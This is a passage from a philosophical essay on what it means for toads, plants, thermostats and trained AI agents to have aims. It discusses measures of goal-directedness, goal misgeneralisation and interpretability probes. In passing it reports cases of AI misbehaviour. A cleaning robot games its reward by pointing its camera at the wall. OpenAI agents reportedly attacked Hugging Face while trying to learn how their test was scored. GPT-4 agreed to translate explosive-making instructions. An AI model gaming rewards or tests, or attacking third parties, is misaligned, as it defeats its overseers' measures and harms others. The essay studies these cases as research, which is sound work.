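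Sims questions where Adams draws the line. Adams says he is following the practice of cognitive scientists, but many of them study abilities that do not need concepts. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that its position in his view stays steady. If Adams replies that research on such abilities is not really about cognition, he needs to show this without assuming his own criterion.

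Sims agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, but thinks intentionality comes in degrees. He measures it by how far into the future an organism's states allow it to adapt its behaviour. Taken alone, this measure gives odd results, since a mallow leaf that prepares for sunrise hours ahead would rank above a toad about to snap. Sims could reply that looking further ahead counts only when it depends on several interacting levels of control, but we would then have to compare the mechanisms as well as the time spans.

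Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* instead defends the idea that a state can represent what reliably causes it, provided that we are treating the system as an organism. This condition excludes the garage door but not the flytrap. Anyone who finds it absurd that a flytrap represents its prey will want a stricter condition, such as Burge's. Sims has argued that even plants could meet a version of Burge's condition if "accurate" meant accurate enough to guide behaviour, although Burge distinguishes accuracy from usefulness.

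We can accept that roots have aims without deciding whether they think. A root that grows away from salt changes direction according to where the salt is, presumably because this helped earlier plants survive. On the sparse reading, the statement that the root is avoiding salt is therefore literally true, and it is not a claim about cognition. Adams leaves out this possibility by offering only a choice between metaphor and cognition.

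The drawback is that we learn little about what kind of creature we are dealing with from knowing that it has an aim. If roots and bacteria have aims as well as toads, we need other evidence to distinguish them, such as size constancy or learning from a sting. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests that thinking of plants as cognitive may be valuable mainly because it directs research towards particular abilities and their causes. The same is true of attributing aims, since someone who suspects that a root is avoiding salt has a reason to move the salt and see where the root goes.

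## Artificial agents: whose aim it is, and how to find it

People often say a thermostat turns the heating on because it "thinks" the room is too cold. Lipski sees no harm in this as long as nobody supposes that the thermostat has a concept of a room or of cold. The remark connects the temperature with what the thermostat does, and only the speaker needs those concepts to make it.

Lipski also points out that thermostats reliably respond to cold in this way because an engineer who knew what a cold room was designed them to. The explanation of the thermostat's "belief" therefore ends with somebody who has the concepts in full. If we say that an infant believes her toy is under a blanket, the explanation ends with the infant, whose grasp of the concepts is at best partial. Lipski concludes that the infant is a better example than the thermostat of a weakened form of belief.

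The same reasoning applies to aims. A thermostat exists because people want warm rooms, so we naturally attribute the aim of keeping the room warm to the householder or the engineer. The toad is more like the infant, since nobody designed it to catch prey.

Describing a machine by its aims can be useful even if we leave this question open. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) separate the question of whether such descriptions help people predict a robot from the question of whether the robot has a mind. People who watch Donald Duck chase the chipmunks that stole his popcorn say he is angry, though they know he has no mental states. Thellman and Ziemke quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. Dennett thought a chess computer's moves, by contrast, were practically impossible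 to predict without such attributions. When Thellman and Ziemke wrote, many experiments had shown that people describe robots in mental terms, but hardly any had tested whether this improved their predictions.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Lipski's explanation works for the thermostat because the engineer decided exactly when the switch should close. Engineers do not write the behaviour of many newer systems. They set up a process of training, which in its simplest form, called reinforcement learning, goes like this:

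1. An artificial neural network starts with arbitrary settings, called weights, and so acts more or less at random.
2. A program gives the network a number, the reward, whenever a certain outcome occurs.
3. An algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.
4. After many repetitions the engineers stop the process, and the weights usually stay fixed from then on.

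The engineers know what they rewarded. They generally don't know how the finished weights produce one action rather than another.

Training resembles natural selection closely enough that it may give a system functions of its own. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. After training, some of its weights steer it towards coins, and they have their values partly because steering it there brought reward. This fits the idea of a selected function. Training involves no ancestors or offspring, but neither does an animal's learning, which Papineau and Dretske accept as a source of functions. Some weights will have survived only because changing them made no difference to the reward, and on this account they have no function, just as some inherited traits have none.

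Where a selection process came from does not seem to decide whose aim it produced, so the function that results from a reward need not belong to the people who chose it. For centuries, shepherds have bred dogs to round up sheep. The shepherds' preferences explain why sheepdogs have this tendency, but a dog that runs round a flock itself aims to round up the sheep, and may go on doing so when the shepherd wants it to stop.

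Training can also reward something other than what people want. An engineer might want a robot to keep a floor clean and reward it whenever its camera detects no dirt. If the robot learns to point its camera at the wall, it does so because this stopped the camera from detecting dirt. The engineer's concept of a clean floor explains why she set up the training but not why the robot looks at the wall. Lipski notes that the infant's case might be more like the thermostat's if her response depended on something she had learned, because people with the full concepts could then be part of what caused the learning. The robot example shows that such people can be part of the explanation even when their concepts don't match what the system does.

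### Measuring an aim with a mouse and some cheese

Computer scientists have tried to replace judgements like these with formal tests, and several use the example of a mouse looking for cheese. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right square, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse makes one move, and then the experimenter sets up the next trial.

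Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing such a system. A device has a separate rule for each thing it may observe. In this case one rule gives the probability of going left when the cheese is on the left, and another gives the probability when it is on the right. An agent has a goal and a general error rate. We calculate how probable the mouse's actual moves would be on each description, averaging over all possible values of the unknown probabilities. If we start with even odds, then by Bayes' rule

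P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the moves if the mouse is an agent and D is their probability if it is a device.

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese in all ten trials, five on each side, and that cheese is the only goal we consider. Each of the device's two rules has to account for five matching moves. The average of *p*⁵ over all values of *p* between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so D is 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The agent's single error rate covers all ten moves, so A is the average of *p*¹⁰, or 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 36/47, about 77 per cent. The agent description is more probable because it has only one unknown number, while the device description has two.

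MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how much better we can predict the mouse if we assume that it has a certain goal. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the calculation has four steps:

1. Imagine a range of mice with every possible level of success at getting cheese, each behaving as randomly as that level allows.
2. Choose the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is the one that also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
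3. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50.
4. Subtract the figure for pure guesswork, ln 0.5 or −0.69. The result is 0.19.

The table shows both methods applied to three mice. For the first method, each mouse had ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, and the second mouse made one mistake on each side.

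| Behaviour of the mouse | Probability that it is an agent, by the method of Orseau and colleagues | Score for the goal of getting cheese, by the method of MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 77% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 65% | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 1% | 0 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese would also score 0.69 by the second method, since we could predict its movements just as well from where the cheese was. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

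Orseau and colleagues tried their method on an object moving through a larger grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the object went straight to one of them, its path was about 900 times more probable if it was an agent than if it was a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. An object that ran in circles, or that turned whenever it met a wall, counted as a device. An object that headed for the magenta balloon and then went to the green one counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed its goal to change. Allowing for such changes would matter for toads, which stop hunting in the mating season.

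The comparison resembles Bennett's single-mechanism test, but produces a probability. It also explains why people disagree about thermostats. "It turns the heating on below a certain temperature" and "it keeps the room near a certain temperature" are about equally simple, so neither description has much advantage.

In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, agents moved on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one side and were rewarded for reaching a goal region. As this region was enlarged, the best possible agents scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more ways of moving would have succeeded anyway. A narrower goal, of reaching only the nearest squares in the region, predicted the agents' movements better. The goal that best predicts an agent's movements is therefore not always the one it was rewarded for reaching. Similarly, "small shapes moving lengthwise" predicts a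 toad's snaps better than "prey" does, although prey fed its ancestors.

### What would happen if the world were different

Both methods use only what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to this feature of Orseau and colleagues' method, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as possible, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

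In their version of the example, the mouse stands on ice. It slides the opposite way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse cannot see or smell where the cheese is. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. A mouse that notices this over many trials and begins to go left is an agent. One that keeps going right is not, however well it did before.

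Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on in cold rooms and make them colder. The thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced different behaviour in a different world, but the finished system has fixed weights and cannot adapt.

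The same conclusion holds for Sperry's frogs. Their strikes had different results after the operation, but the frogs never adjusted how they struck. Only natural selection could have changed how frogs strike, so on this definition the agent would be the frog together with its evolution.

Kenton and colleagues are right that we often need the history of a simple system to explain its aim, as we do for the toad on the functional account. It doesn't follow that the history has the aim. We say that the frog is trying to catch the fly, and it would be odd to say this of the frog and natural selection together. Their definition works better for discovering where an aim came from than for deciding what has one.

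*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to define intention. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. Destroying the car was only a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been certain to produce the outcome.

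If we don't know a system's goals, we can guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If the mouse stops heading for the cheese once it is certain to get cheese wherever it goes, getting cheese was the reason for its movements. The test assumes that the mouse can learn that the cheese is guaranteed.

Whether a system could have changed the outcome also matters, particularly after an accident. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, discuss a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. They calculate the probability of a collision under the driving policy most likely to cause one and under the policy least likely to, and call the difference the car's "scope of agency". For the mouse on ice, the scope is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. If the ice made it slide the wrong way half the time, both probabilities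 would be 0.50 and the scope would be zero, so we could learn nothing from its choices about whether it wanted the cheese. Where the scope is large, they check how close the car's behaviour came to the policy most likely to cause a collision. They also repeat the analysis for similar situations, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The character always starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is normally at the right end. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. Ward and colleagues report that the agent was still good at avoiding obstacles and enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this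 goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In the agent's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, just as catching prey and hitting a small moving shape nearly always were for the toad's ancestors. Moving the coin separates reaching it from reaching the end, as Ewert's card separated catching prey from hitting a small moving shape.

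Ward and colleagues apply their test of intention to this agent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of it, the agent no longer needed to travel to get the coin, but it still went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did. By contrast, agents trained on levels with coins in many places collected coins wherever they were. Such an agent no longer set off for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

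The first agent's history, though, suggests that it was after the coin and made a mistake. The reward came from the coin, so if the coin had been elsewhere during training, running to the end would have earned nothing, and the algorithm would not have strengthened that behaviour. Prey counts as the toad's target by the same kind of reasoning.

We should resist this conclusion. The agent's behaviour had the function of getting coins, but an aim also requires a systematic relation between the behaviour and its object. The toad turns further to the left if the worm is further to the left, whereas the agent ran past the coin when it was further to the left. The agent's movements varied instead with the obstacles between it and the end of the level. It is better to say that the agent was heading for the end, and that training gave it this aim because the coins were there.

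This answer leaves open whether the agent was trying to reach the wall at the end or just to go right. An experimenter could test this by building levels that continue past the wall or bend back to the left, although the agent might behave in a way that fits neither description.

Claims about the function of a trained behaviour are much easier to test than claims about selected functions in animals. Engineers can repeat a training run with the coin in a different place and compare the resulting agents, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of toads with inedible beetles. Engineers also have a record of every reward.

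Behavioural scores have trouble with such changes of surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure describes a system only in the situations they tested. Two agents with almost identical rules can get very different scores if they make different first moves, because they then spend their time in different parts of the grid. The researchers suggest that an agent's true goal may be the one that still predicts its behaviour when the situation changes. That would favour the end of the level over the coin as the agent's goal, but only for the changes to the levels that people have thought to try.

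### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network works by examining its internal activity. They can record from every unit and change any of them, whereas Ewert could record from only a few cells at a time. They often train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact about the network's surroundings from this activity alone. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about that fact.

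*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with behavioural tests. A language model is a network that produces text, and it becomes an agent when a program turns its text into actions. The model had to find its way across a grid to a goal. The researchers varied the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals, and compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. It did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they transformed a grid without making it harder.

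The probes showed that the model's internal activity contained a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. Its moves mostly fitted this map, even where they were not the best moves for the real grid. Behaviour alone could not have shown this, because an agent that takes a wrong turn may be indifferent to the goal or may be correctly following a faulty map. After the model had reasoned in writing about its next move, its internal activity contained less information about positions and more about the action it was about to take.

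A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. A second grid-world study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), estimated an agent's beliefs about the grid from both its internal activity and its reports, and inferred its preferred positions from its moves. To test whether the agent used the information inside it, the study then altered its written reasoning and, separately, its internal representations. Altering the representations affected its choices much less than altering the reasoning did, even when probes could read those representations very well. Ewert's recordings from the T5.2 cells also left open whether the toad used the information found there.

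Some researchers hope to detect goals directly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the network had received rewards rarely or often. Xu and Rivera took rare rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that such a classifier cannot distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed one, for example winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

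A complete account of how a network works might not settle what the network aims at, for the same reason that a complete account of the toad's brain did not settle what the toad aims at. If interpretability researchers found a unit in the CoinRun agent that responded to the wall at the end of the level, they would know what guides its running, but they would still need its training record to know that it runs there because of coins.

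### Language-model agents

A toad's aim is fairly clear even though it has no language, while the aims of language-model agents are often hard to identify despite their fluent language.

A language model's aim on a given occasion might come from any of several sources. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it to give answers that people or other programs rate as helpful and harmless, and often to complete tasks as well. Finally, a user gives it an instruction. Measuring how strongly the model aims at producing the text it produces would not help to choose between these sources because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, every system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

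We could ask a model what its aims are, and its answer would be some evidence, but we would have to check it against what the model does. We usually believe a person who tells us she is looking for her keys, but a model would have learned in training, from human writing, to make plausible statements about its aims whatever its behaviour was directed at.

Ward and colleagues did this with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say the word "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped giving these hints when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but still gave them when the user mentioned an apple instead. By their test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". In another conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help, but when the user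 added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

In a third case, GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test gives the strange result that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped translating once he already knew. Ward and colleagues think the remark may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or made harmlessness count for more than helpfulness. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can change other things too. The experiments with toads are cleaner in this respect, because a toad learns nothing about the experimenter from a moving strip of card.

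A model may also have the ability to reach a goal but not use it fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate having an ability from using it. The researchers tested models on the parts of a task and used the results to predict how well each should do on the whole task. If a task has three parts and a model can do each nine times out of ten, it should complete the task about 73 times out of 100. If it completes only 50, something other than lack of ability is holding it back. The tasks required the models to gather information, think hard and carry out a plan. Most models fell short of their ability on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information.

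This distinction is helpful, but something other than a weak aim could explain the shortfall. Combining several abilities may itself be an ability, which the separate tests would not measure. Newer models have also replaced the ones in this study, so we learn more from the result about how to test an agent than about how agents behave now.

Philosophers disagree about what such results mean. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on how the researcher describes the goal and the surroundings. They ask whether a mouse that goes for the cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or keep it for later. They also describe a mouse in a grid with no cheese, which MacDermott and colleagues give a score of zero for the goal of getting cheese, since it cannot affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard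 answer that every way of behaving then scores zero, so the score cannot be used to show that this mouse is less interested in cheese than another. The difficulties grow when there are two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a model fits a system.

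The example of the absent cheese is a good objection to scores that use only actual behaviour. It is less of a problem if we ask what the mouse would do if there were cheese, as we did with the toad and the card. The questions about detail also apply to animals and people. We may never settle whether a toad is after prey or small moving food, but it is certainly not after pebbles. Similarly, it can be a plain fact that an agent ran to the end of the level and not to the coin, even if no experiment could determine its goal in every detail.

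Other work is more favourable to attributing aims to language models. An agent that hints at yellow fruit, then mentions monkeys, and stops when the user says "banana" pursues one outcome in several ways. It therefore comes closer than a snapping toad to meeting Ward's 2026 condition for desire-like states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models have internal representations according to the main theories of representation. It finds the evidence inconclusive on whether they also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

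Kenton and colleagues' definition can support arguments both for and against calling a language model an agent. The model's weights are fixed while people use it, which suggests that it is no more an agent than a thermostat is. But it can adapt within a conversation when someone tells it that its actions will have different effects, as GPT-4 did when told about the ambulance. Ward and colleagues rely on this ability when they treat GPT-4 as an agent.

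It also bears on whether we may describe these systems richly. Unlike a toad, a language-model agent will often change course when we give it a reason, which is part of what Lipski requires for rich representation. Lipski's other requirement is that the norms of reasoning themselves shape the response. The translation case shows how difficult this is to establish, because an added sentence may work as a reason or merely as a cue.

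Investigators already have to attribute aims to artificial agents in real events. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents which attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to get the answers. Such a claim can be right or wrong even if we haven't decided whether the agents had beliefs. To support it, investigators need evidence of what the agents would have done if only the scoring method or only the answers had been available.

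### Consciousness, interests and moral status

We can infer very little about how we ought to treat something from its having an aim in this sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition, describes the agency it covers as functional and not phenomenal. Functional agency concerns how a system acts on its surroundings, and a system could have it without having any experiences.

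Fluent language does not show that an agent has experiences either. Lipski argues that a computer with suitable sensors and programs could learn our whole language, including the words for pains and tastes, even if it felt nothing. We teach one another these words by connecting them with things everyone can observe, and a computer could learn the same connections. So a language-model agent's statement that it wants to continue a task does not prove that it would mind stopping.

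Having an aim also does not give something interests, in the sense that events can be good or bad for it. When the CoinRun agent fails to reach the end of the level, nothing happens to it, since its weights stay as they were. A toad that keeps missing its prey will starve. But dying as a result of failure may not be enough to give something interests either, because a root that grows into salty soil also dies, and few people think we owe anything to roots. Many philosophers hold that only a being that can feel has interests that matter morally. On their view, the important question about toads is whether they can suffer, and we could know all their aims without knowing that.

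Some views do give weight to agency. On desire theories of well-being, a good life consists in getting what one wants, so a system with real desires might be better or worse off without being conscious. Kantians base moral status on the capacity to choose ends and act for reasons. Both views require much more than a sparse aim, so they would exclude the thermostat, the CoinRun agent and probably the toad, but they might one day include language-model agents. On a more cautious view, flexible pursuit of goals matters as evidence of consciousness. Biologists use such evidence when an animal tolerates harm to get food but gives up when the harm becomes too great. This evidence is harder to use for a system that has learned from human writing how conscious beings behave.
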